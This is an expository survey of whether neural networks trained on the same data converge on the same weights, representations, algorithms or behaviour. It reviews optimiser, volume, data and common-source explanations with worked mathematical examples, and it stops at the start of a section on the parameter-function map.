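# Do neural networks trained under the same pressures converge on the same solutions?

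## What convergence means and how it might be explained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using examples. Two training runs on the same examples usually end with different weights, because each run starts from random values and goes through the examples in a random order. Yet the trained networks tend to perform about equally well, often give the same answers, and sometimes carry out similar internal steps. Machine learning researchers call this tendency convergence, convergent learning or universality. They disagree about how far it goes and what causes it.

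### How training works and what it leaves open

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output through layers of simple operations, with $\theta$ standing for all the weights. The data are usually pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The task takes the form of a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The learning rule lowers the loss, almost always by some form of gradient descent: compute the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and take a small step the other way,

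$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Practitioners repeat this many thousands of times, and usually estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Data, loss, architecture, starting weights and optimiser together make up the training recipe. Any part of the recipe that favours some outcomes over others is a training pressure.

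A recipe of this kind can leave many solutions possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) works through the case of a model with two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on a single example, the input (1, 2) with target 1. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fits this example perfectly. For instance, (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) all fit, but on the new input (1, 0) they output 1, 0 and 0.2 respectively.

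Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) cites a result by Cooper that, for a network with $m$ weights and $n$ examples, the settings with zero training error form a surface of dimension $m-n$. A network with a million weights and ten thousand examples would have 990,000 independent directions in which its weights could change while keeping the training error at zero. Some of the settings on that surface generalise very poorly, meaning they fail on inputs outside the training set. It is therefore surprising that separate training runs should end near each other in any sense.

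### Where the question came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues posed the question in roughly its present form in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the same architecture but different random starting weights. All four scored between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. Li and colleagues then recorded how strongly each unit (a single neuron or filter) responded across the validation images, and matched it to the unit in a second network whose responses correlated with it best. In the first layer the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features turned up in both networks and others in only one. Groups of units also tended to cover the same small space of patterns even where the individual units differed. The networks had therefore learned partly the same things, and the degree of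 similarity depended on whether one compared units or groups of units.

Five years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made universality one of three claims about networks that they called speculative. They proposed that analogous features, and analogous circuits (features plus the weights connecting them), form across models and tasks. They had found units that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four vision architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They argued that the answer affects how researchers should study the inside of networks. If universality holds, researchers could catalogue visual features as chemists catalogue elements, but if it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that those stop changing. Later work extended the question to models of different kinds of data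 and produced the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that capable models are approaching one shared representation of the world.

### Four levels of likeness

From here on, *solution* means what a trained network does to fit its data. We can describe a solution at four levels.

The lowest level is the weights. Comparing two lists of weights directly means little, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list but not the function the network computes. Two of the layers in Li and colleagues' networks had 4,096 units each, and the units in each layer can be ordered in 4,096 factorial ways. Any sensible comparison of weights therefore allows for reordering.

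A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity the input produces in that layer, and researchers compare two networks by how these patterns relate to one another over many inputs. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that "the same representation" has a definite meaning only once we specify which changes merely redescribe a representation. Angles between patterns are real properties of the representation if only rotation and uniform rescaling count as redescription, but not if any invertible linear map does.

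Comparing networks at the level of algorithms means comparing the steps they take from input to output. Olah and colleagues found that one vision network detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and joins them only at the end. It could instead have looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Two networks that used these different methods might still label most photographs identically.

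Behaviour, finally, is the outputs themselves, and here the choice of inputs matters a great deal. Two networks that both fit the training data must agree on it, so their agreement there is no discovery. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs, where the data did not dictate an answer, is far more telling. (A *strategy* is a solution described as a way of achieving the training objective, whether as an algorithm or as a pattern of behaviour.)

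These levels come apart easily. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every optimal setting of the weights in two-layer networks without nonlinear steps. Two of the freedoms they describe fit into an example small enough to check by hand. Let a network have three inputs, two hidden units and one output, and let the correct output be $x_1$. The training inputs are P = (2, 0, 0), Q = (2, 1, 0) and R = (1, 0, 0), so the third input is always zero. Here are three networks that fit perfectly:

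| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | 0 | first hidden unit |
| B | $x_1$ | $10x_2$ | first hidden unit |
| C | $x_1 + 5x_3$ | 0 | first hidden unit |

A and B compute the same function on every input. But in A, P and Q produce the same hidden activity, while in B the hidden activity for P is ten units from that for Q and only one from that for R, so P has a different nearest neighbour in each network. A and C have the same hidden activity and outputs on all the training inputs, but on the input (2, 0, 1), which is not in the training set, A returns 2 and C returns 7.

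The effect also occurs in larger networks. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the combined hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of the predicted labels on the training set. So success at the task cannot fully explain why separately trained networks share a representation when they do. In linear networks, resistance to noise in the weights forces the representation to follow the task, but low error on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not.

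*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict part of this, since it derives functional similarity from representational similarity. The conflict is mostly over definitions. That paper counts two representations as similar when they agree on the task of reconstructing the input, which determines what could be computed from them. Braun and colleagues study what the network's own final layer actually computes, and two networks with the same hidden activity can have different final layers.

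### Simplicity bias and implicit regularisation

A learner's inductive bias is its preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Engineers sometimes add such a preference deliberately, which is called explicit regularisation. One example is weight decay, which penalises large weights. But networks often generalise well without any penalty, as the review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes, so explicit regularisation cannot account for their success.

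*Simplicity bias* and *implicit regularisation* are easy to confuse. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to fit their training data with simple functions, by some stated measure of simplicity. Implicit regularisation is a claim about where such a preference comes from, namely the dynamics of the optimiser rather than a term in the loss. Zhao's somewhat wider definition also includes the starting weights and the way the model is parameterised. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) observes that most theory describes implicit regularisation as a bias towards simpler functions, and Simon and colleagues list both terms among the names for a single idea.

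The two-weight model shows why the two terms should be kept apart. With small steps, gradient descent on that model ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. From (0, 0) it reaches (0.2, 0.4), the shortest weight vector on the line, which can fairly be called simple. From (5, 0) it reaches (4.2, −1.6), which is not simple, though the optimiser is just as much the cause. Conversely, *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that networks with random weights are already biased towards simple functions before any optimiser is applied. Neither term implies good results. Zhao warns that whether an implicit preference helps depends on the data and the architecture.

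### Four explanations, and a doubt about the measurements

According to the *optimiser account*, networks converge because gradient descent steers them to particular solutions. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) put forward an early version in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, after training networks of increasing size on MNIST. Thirty-two hidden units were enough for zero training error, but the error on new images kept falling as more units were added, with no explicit regularisation. On the classical view, the extra units should have let the network overfit, that is, fit accidents of the training set at the expense of new cases. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that optimisation was leading to solutions of low complexity, since in a large network most zero-error solutions "would horribly overfit". The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023)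 liken different optimisers to different routes down a hill that end at different beaches. The MNIST experiment establishes that something other than network size keeps overfitting in check. The team conjectured that the optimiser was responsible, but they got almost identical behaviour from a rather different gradient method.

On the *volume account*, the optimiser matters much less. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) considers the map from weight settings to the functions they compute. Many settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) measures a function's share of the settings as the probability $P(f)$ that randomly drawn weights produce it. If simple functions take up most of the volume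 of weight space, almost any search that fits the data will find one, and gradient descent is merely a fast search. The claim that this explains generalisation is called the volume hypothesis. A general argument from information theory supports it, but the 2019 paper concedes that the argument shows only that a strongly biased map will favour simple outputs, not why a neural network's map should be biased at all. The volume hypothesis also conflicts with the view of Neyshabur and colleagues, who took the typical zero-error solution to be a bad one.

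According to the *data account*, networks converge because structure in the data or the task leaves few good solutions. No learner can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so deep learning must depend on regularities that its datasets share. Simon and colleagues point out that many kinds of images and sounds have similar power-law spectra, and that word frequencies follow Zipf's law in many languages. Different learners that exploit the same regularities may well resemble each other. This is most plausible for behaviour. Given the elephants, the structure of the data isn't enough to explain similar representations, and some further pressure, such as one towards small weights, must cause the hidden layers to reflect that structure.

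According to the *common-source account*, models are alike because people built them from the same materials. Two language models may have trained on much of the same web text, one may have trained on the other's outputs, and developers copy one another's recipes. On this account, the likeness comes from particular shared documents, outputs and settings, and should fade as those diverge. The data account instead attributes it to regularities that any good sample of the subject would contain. Li and colleagues' four networks shared everything except their starting weights, so comparing them cannot distinguish the common-source account from the other three.

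Some of the measured similarity may also be an artefact of how it is measured. Olah and colleagues noted that two units can be correlated while detecting different things, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Braun and colleagues tested a common method for comparing whole layers, which predicts one network's activity from another's by linear regression. They found that the score depended mainly on which type of solution the networks had and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Simon and colleagues cite 2026 work in which the apparent convergence of large models depends crucially on the choice of metric.

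The four accounts can all be true. Data might narrow the field to a few kinds of function, volume might make the simple ones easy to find, the optimiser might add its own preference, and a shared recipe would then reproduce the result across laboratories. Their relative importance may also vary with the setting and the level. Simon and colleagues report that in deep linear networks, representations provably converge because of SGD's implicit regularisation, while in more varied settings recent evidence points to the structure of data. The accounts differ in their predictions of what would happen if one factor changed and the others stayed fixed, for instance if random search replaced gradient descent.

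## Mathematical results on what gradient descent selects

Mathematicians can directly check claims of the optimiser account in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Simon and colleagues compare such networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve to build intuition for systems they cannot solve. The existing proofs cover linear models, networks with several linear layers, and some networks of ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise). To explain convergence, a proof must identify the kind of solution gradient descent favours and show that this solution depends little on the starting weights, which differ between runs.

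### Two weights and one equation

Return to the two-weight model and its single training input (1, 2), but raise the target to 5, so that the perfect fits lie on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. With the squared loss $L = \tfrac12 r^2$, where $r = w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$ is the error, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = r\,(1, 2).$$

The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction. Starting from (0, 0), the weights follow $(t, 2t)$ and meet the line when $t + 4t = 5$, at (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), they follow $(3 + t, 2t)$ and meet it at (3.4, 0.8). Because the direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line, this model ends at the fit nearest to its start. From the origin, that is the fit with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector), about 2.24 compared with 3.49 for (3.4, 0.8).

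The argument carries over to linear regression with any number of weights. The gradient is always a combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of them. Runs from different random starts keep different perpendicular parts and agree closely only if the starting weights are small. We also cannot use this model to distinguish the optimiser account from the volume account. If we draw the two starting weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, the end points of gradient descent scatter along the line around (1, 2), with exactly the same distribution as if we had drawn weights at random and kept only those that fit.

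Now write each weight as a difference of squares, $w_1 = u_1^2 - v_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2 - v_2^2$, and train the $u$s and $v$s instead. The model can compute the same functions as before, since any number is a difference of two squares. Set all four new weights to the same starting value $\alpha$, so that $(w_1, w_2)$ again starts at (0, 0). If the steps are very small, we can treat training as continuous motion, called gradient flow. The chain rule gives

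$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -2r x_i u_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = 2r x_i v_i.$$

Each quantity changes in proportion to its own size, which makes the growth exponential. Let $s = -2\int r\,dt$ stand for the accumulated push from the error. Then $u_i = \alpha e^{x_i s}$ and $v_i = \alpha e^{-x_i s}$, and since the inputs are 1 and 2,

$$w_1 = \alpha^2(e^{2s} - e^{-2s}), \qquad w_2 = \alpha^2(e^{4s} - e^{-4s}).$$

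Training stops when $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. If $\alpha$ is tiny, $s$ has to become large before that happens, and the negative exponentials drop out. What remains is $w_1 \approx \alpha^2e^{2s}$ and $w_2 \approx \alpha^2e^{4s}$, so $w_1 \approx \alpha\sqrt{w_2}$. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, $w_1$ goes to zero and $w_2$ to 2.5. The second weight has twice the growth rate because its input is twice as large, and from a tiny start it fits the example before the first weight has properly left zero. If $\alpha$ is large, $s$ stays small, both exponentials are nearly straight lines, and the weights keep the ratio 1 to 2. Solving the equations for four starting values gives:

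| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

All four runs begin with the same predictor, which outputs zero for everything. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses how training changes with the starting scale in a family of linear networks of varying depth. With a large starting scale, a network is in the "kernel regime" and trains much like a linear model with fixed features. With a small one, it enters a "rich" regime and can reach quite different solutions.

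Both end points can be called simple, but in different senses. The first, (1, 2), has the shortest weight vector. The second, (0, 2.5), uses only one input and has the smallest sum of absolute values, 2.5 against 3. On the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The data, the loss and the set of available functions were the same in both cases, so a claim that gradient descent finds simple solutions must also specify how the model turns weights into functions and where training started.

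### Maximum margin

In classification the starting point can matter less. Suppose each label $y$ is +1 or −1 and a linear model predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. If some linear predictor separates the two classes, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the logistic loss, and the simpler exponential loss $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, but neither ever reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore increases the weights forever, and only their direction can converge.

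Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance from the nearest training example is as large as possible. To simplify the notation, flip the sign of every input with label −1, so that all labels become +1. The weights after $t$ steps are then

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n,$$

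where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$. The theorem requires separable data, a learning rate below a threshold that depends on the data, and a smooth loss that decreases to zero with an exponential tail. It allows any starting point. The reason is that each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-w\cdot x_n}$. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate, because their exponentials shrink most slowly. The weights thus become a combination of those examples alone, as the maximum-margin solution requires.

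We can reuse the input (1, 2), now with label +1. The weights still move only along (1, 2), so from (3, 0) they again pass through $(3+t, 2t)$. But $t$ now grows without limit, so the initial 3 eventually becomes negligible, though very slowly. With the exponential loss and a learning rate of 1, the weights are near (5.5, 5.0) after a million steps. After a trillion steps they are near (8.2, 10.5), and the ratio of the second weight to the first is about 1.3, while its limit is 2. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all datasets, the distance to the limiting direction falls only as $1/\log k$ after $k$ steps, while the loss falls as $1/k$. Two real training runs may therefore stop long before their weights point in nearly the same direction.

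The result is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, changes the bias. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, instead maximises a margin based on the sum of absolute weights, if its steps are small enough.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to a large class of deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks qualify once we remove their bias terms (the constants added at each unit), and $L$ is then the number of layers. For such networks, Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as

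$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n y_n f(x_n;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

which corrects for the fact that larger weights inflate every output. They assume an exponential-type loss and a network that at some point classifies every training example correctly with a sufficiently low loss. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow. They prove a similar result for ordinary gradient descent, but only for smooth networks, and ReLU networks are not smooth.

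In their experiments on MNIST digits, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss shrank, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below $10^{-800}$, which no ordinary training run reaches. Researchers have since used margin maximisation to explain what some small networks learn when trained on modular addition.

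The paper proves that the weights' direction approaches Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of the problem of minimising $\|\theta\|^2$ while every example keeps a margin of at least 1, which is a weaker result than the margin maximisation in its title. Any optimum of this problem must satisfy the first-order conditions that define a KKT point, but a KKT point need not be an optimum, just as level ground can be a mountain pass rather than the bottom of a valley. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, asked when the KKT point is an optimum. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, it is always a global optimum. For two-layer fully connected ReLU networks, it may not even be a local optimum, and they constructed a dataset on which gradient flow from a random start ends at such a point with positive probability. In one of their constructions,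 a hidden unit stays exactly as it started while another grows without limit, so the first becomes negligible by comparison. They proved that the KKT point is a local optimum for two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights if every training example gives every hidden unit a non-zero input. Even under that assumption, local optimality is not guaranteed for networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks.

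This is a serious gap for convergence, because a problem can have many KKT points and Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't rule out different runs reaching different ones. Even a true maximum margin in the weights can produce different predictors in different architectures. Vardi and colleagues describe earlier results on what minimising the total weight norm does in two-layer linear networks. In a fully connected network, it minimises the length of the overall linear predictor. In a diagonal network, where each input has its own chain of weights, it minimises the sum of the absolute values of the predictor's coefficients. In a convolutional network with full-width filters, it minimises the sum of the absolute values of the predictor's Fourier coefficients. The architecture has the same role here as the squares in the two-weight example.

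### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Other results concern filling in a matrix from partial information, such as a table of film ratings with most entries missing. Suppose we know that a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has top row (1, 2) and can be written as $UU^\top$ for some matrix $U$. The bottom row is then $(2, x)$, where $x$ can be any number from 4 upwards. At $x = 4$ the second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank one, meaning that a single pattern generates all of it. This choice also has the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate patterns).

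*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) reported that gradient descent on $U$ tends to find solutions with a low nuclear norm, even when $U$ is large enough to allow any rank. With a starting norm of $10^{-4}$ and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the nuclear norm of the solutions was almost the smallest possible. The paper conjectured that it would reach the minimum exactly in the limit as the step size and starting weights went to zero. It proved this for the case where the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them doesn't matter. A single change of coordinates then makes them all diagonal and splits the problem into a separate equation for each eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the square of an exponentially growing number, as in the worked example, and tiny starting weights again favour a few large values over many moderate ones. *Implicit Regularization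 in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended the theorem from two factors to any number.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) disproved the general conjecture with counterexamples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They also showed that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from an infinitesimal start is equivalent to a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning, which looks for a low-rank fit and raises the rank only when it gets stuck. This procedure often chooses the same matrix as minimizing the nuclear norm. But it describes the steps of training rather than only the end point, and it seems to be the better description of what gradient descent does.

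### Strong patterns before weak ones

A linear network with two layers shows where such a route comes from. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights are small, balanced between the layers and aligned with the patterns in the data. The network's learning then splits into separate problems, one for each pattern linking inputs to outputs. Let one such pattern have strength $s$, and let the two layers represent it as a product $ab$. With loss $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$ and equal factors $a = b$, the learned strength $m = ab$ obeys

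$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(s - m).$$

The factor $m$ on the right means that a pattern the network has barely begun to learn grows slowly at first, then exponentially, and then levels off at $s$. Starting from $m_0$, it reaches half its final strength at time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\log\frac{s - m_0}{m_0}.$$

With $m_0 = 0.001$, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final value at time 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 does so at time 3.45. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1 per cent of its final value. In a single-layer model the equation would be $dm/dt = s - m$, and both patterns would reach the halfway point at time 0.69. The patterns are therefore learned in stages because of the layered product and the small initial value, while the data determine only the order.

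If practical networks behave similarly, runs that stop early should agree on the strong patterns and differ mainly on the weak ones. Learning in stages also suggests why a network might never learn some patterns. In the worked example, either input alone could have fitted the target, with weights (5, 0) or (0, 2.5). When the weights started tiny, the second grew faster and brought the error to zero, which left no gradient to increase the first.

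### When one cue displaces another

Trained networks show a similar effect, with complexity in place of size. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) cites experiments by Arpit et al. (2017) and Shah et al. (2020) as evidence that networks learn the simplest predictive patterns first. If these suffice for the task, a network may ignore more complex ones entirely. A complex cue presumably needs several weights to grow together, which would slow its start and let the simple cue remove the error first, though the two-weight example doesn't prove this.

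Chang and Khanna propose a different mechanism, based on which solutions SGD can stay near. Close to a perfect fit, each step of SGD multiplies the displacement from that fit by $I - \eta H_t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. If every batch contains the full dataset, the fit is stable when $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Small batches add noise, and stability then also depends on coherence, Chang and Khanna's term for how much different examples curve the loss in the same directions. For $n$ examples that each have one curved direction and equal curvature, coherence is $n$ if they all share the direction and 1 if the directions are perpendicular. Coherence is high in a network that uses common features for many examples and low in one that memorises each example in a separate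 hidden unit. For the same overall curvature, SGD can therefore move away from the memorising solution at a lower learning rate.

This argument depends on comparing solutions with the same overall curvature. If we instead give each example the same curvature, the overall curvature of the memorising solution is $n$ times smaller, which cancels its disadvantage in their instability condition. The theory still plausibly explains why SGD would leave some memorising solutions, and their experiments with two-layer ReLU networks support this explanation, but the theory doesn't rule out memorisation in general.

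More data can change which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which the learner picks the predictor $p$ that minimises

$$\text{cost of describing } p \; + \; N \times (\text{average excess cost per label using } p).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and both quantities are in bits. A simple rule takes few bits to describe but may predict less well, so it needs more bits to correct its errors as $N$ grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule needs 100 bits plus 0.5 per example and a shape rule needs 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per example. The colour rule has the smaller total up to 2,250 examples, and the shape rule has the smaller total beyond that. If a third rule needs 5,000 bits plus 0.02 per example, it has the smallest total beyond 50,000 examples.

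Marty and colleagues built an image task with three such cues, in which a network classifies a handwritten digit as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determines the label, its colour is an easy but unreliable hint, and a pattern of pixels along the right edge is informative but requires memorising a bank of arbitrary patterns. The theory predicts that a network can rely on colour when it has little data, then on shape with more data, and then on the memorised patterns with more still. Trained networks changed cues along the same trajectory as the optimal compressors. On this account, more data can make a network perform worse under new conditions, because the edge patterns may stop being reliable.

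The experiment supports compression as a description of which rules networks learn, but it does not explain why they learn them. The framework does not specify whether gradient descent or the volume of weight space makes a rule's description short. The length of that description also depends on the learning algorithm, which can have prior knowledge built in, so simplicity is relative here, as it was in the worked example. The framework predicts that two networks trained on the same kind of data may learn systematically different rules if one gets much more of it.

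### What finite steps add

Gradient flow is an idealisation, and real training takes steps of finite size. To see what difference this makes, look for a modified loss $\tilde L = L + \eta L_1$ whose gradient flow, followed for a time $\eta$, ends where one step of gradient descent on $L$ ends. Expanding the flow to second order gives

$$\theta(\eta) = \theta_0 - \eta\nabla L - \eta^2\nabla L_1 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2L\,\nabla L + O(\eta^3).$$

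The actual step ends at $\theta_0 - \eta\nabla L$. The two agree if the $\eta^2$ terms cancel, which requires $\nabla L_1 = \tfrac12\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$. The right-hand side is the gradient of $\tfrac14\|\nabla L\|^2$, so

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

Finite steps thus act as implicit regularisation by adding a small penalty on steep slopes. In the two-weight model, this penalty does not change the solution that training reaches, because the squared gradient is $5r^2$, which only makes the same valley steeper. More generally, the full gradient is zero wherever a network fits the data exactly, so the penalty cannot rank one exact fit above another and can only change the path training takes.

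Small batches change this. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, give the corresponding correction for SGD, in which the penalty is $\tfrac{\eta}{4}$ times the average squared gradient over batches. If the labels contain noise, the gradient can be zero on average and still differ from zero on every individual batch. Consider a network with output $ab$ for the input 1, trained on labels that average 1 with variance $\sigma^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ minimises the expected loss. For the loss $\tfrac12(ab - y)^2$ with one example per batch, the average squared gradient at such a pair is

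$$\sigma^2(a^2 + b^2),$$

which is smallest at $a = b = 1$ or $a = b = -1$. Pure gradient flow never changes $a^2 - b^2$, so a network that starts at (4, 0.25) stays there. Under SGD it slowly drifts towards (1, 1) and loses the trace of its start. This is the missing ingredient for convergence, a force that acts among equally good fits and erases the initial conditions.

The correction has some experimental support. Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after 100 epochs (passes through the data). The gradient then grew, as the theory predicts, because the penalty on it shrinks with the learning rate. They argue that only their corrected loss can explain the rise, which seems too strong a claim to base on one example. The derivation also drops higher powers of the learning rate, which matter when the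 loss is sharply curved.

### A proof that representations match

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, use this force to prove that certain networks share a representation exactly. They study linear networks of any depth whose trainable layers sit between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger model. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and each may receive its own invertible linear transformation of the same data. Under the theorem's conditions, every trainable hidden layer of one network matches every such layer of the other up to a rotation and a change of scale. CKA, a common score that compares the similarities among inputs in two models, would then be exactly 1.

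In a linear network, inserting any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next changes the hidden representation but not the function the network computes. Almost all networks that fit the data perfectly therefore have hidden representations that do not match, as Braun and colleagues' work on such networks would lead us to expect.

A two-layer version without the fixed matrices shows how the proof works. Let the underlying input be $x$ and the label $y = Vx + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $x$. The network sees $Zx$ and computes $W_2W_1Zx$. Write $H = W_1Z$ for the map from the underlying input to the hidden layer. At a perfect fit $W_2H = V$, and the only remaining error is the noise. With the loss $\|W_2W_1Zx - y\|^2$, the average squared gradients for the two layers are

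$$4\,\mathbb E\|W_2^\top\varepsilon\|^2\cdot\mathbb E\|Zx\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\,\mathbb E\|\varepsilon\|^2\cdot\mathbb E\|Hx\|^2.$$

Because noise and input are independent, each average splits into a product, and SGD's penalty is the sum of these two terms. $Z$ now affects the penalty only through $\mathbb E\|Zx\|^2$, which sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Multiplying $H$ by a constant and dividing $W_2$ by it compensates exactly for any change in $\mathbb E\|Zx\|^2$. So networks with different $Z$ have the same best $H$, apart from scale and rotation. In their full proof, Ziyin and Chuang reach the same conclusion for deeper networks by changing two neighbouring layers at a time.

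Ziyin and Chuang argue that the match comes from symmetry, together with a training procedure that picks one member of each symmetric family. A preference for simple functions cannot explain it, because all the competing fits compute the same function. Braun and colleagues found that resistance to weight noise forces a linear network's representation to follow the task. When label noise is equally strong in all directions, the SGD penalty is proportional to how much small weight changes alter the network's outputs, so SGD could supply the pressure that their result requires.

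This makes the theorem the clearest support for the optimiser account at the level of representations, though the shared representation also depends on the task $V$ and on the statistics of the inputs and noise. In the theorem, the two networks share the underlying inputs and the labels, although the abstract describes them as trained on "different data". The match fails if each network's inputs also contain features of their own that affect the labels. The theory predicts that transforming the labels also breaks the match, but no one had tested this when the paper was written.

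Several other assumptions fail in ordinary training. The theorem describes the global minimum of the corrected loss as the learning rate approaches zero, but does not prove that SGD reaches it. A network stuck at a saddle point will not match one that has reached the minimum. The theorem also requires noise that is independent of the input, whereas a real network usually makes larger errors on some inputs than on others. Weight decay, which is common in training, also destroys the exact match. In the two-layer example it penalises $\|HZ^{-1}\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$, and rescaling can no longer undo the effect of $Z$, which stretches some directions more than others. If $Z$ is very uneven, the loss around the matching solution may curve too sharply for SGD to remain stable at a practical learning rate.

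The theorem is also limited to linear networks. Ziyin and Chuang note that in their solution the intermediate layers become rotations that do little meaningful computation, which is why every layer can match every other. Layers in useful networks do more than that. Still, Ziyin and colleagues found near-perfect alignment in an experiment outside the theorem's scope. They trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST after randomly transforming the images, and all pairs of layers aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with tanh units (a smooth nonlinearity). They also found clearly positive alignment between two vision transformers of different sizes trained on ImageNet, but those models share their data and much of their recipe, so any of the four accounts could explain it. Ziyin and Chuang cite measured scores of around 0.2 for real models generally, where their theorem would give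 1.

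## Counting how many weight settings produce each function

Theorems about gradient descent describe where a search ends. The volume account starts earlier, with how much of weight space each function occupies before any search begins. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each weight setting to the function it computes:

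$$\mathcal M:\Theta\to\mathcal F,\qquad \theta\mapsto f_\theta.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of allowed weight settings and $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions the network can express. As before, $P(f)$ is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce the function $f$. The weights are usually drawn from the distribution used to initialize the network. A function here is only a table of outputs, one for each input.

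### A unit with 27 settings

Take a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. There are four possible input pairs, so there are 16 possible functions.

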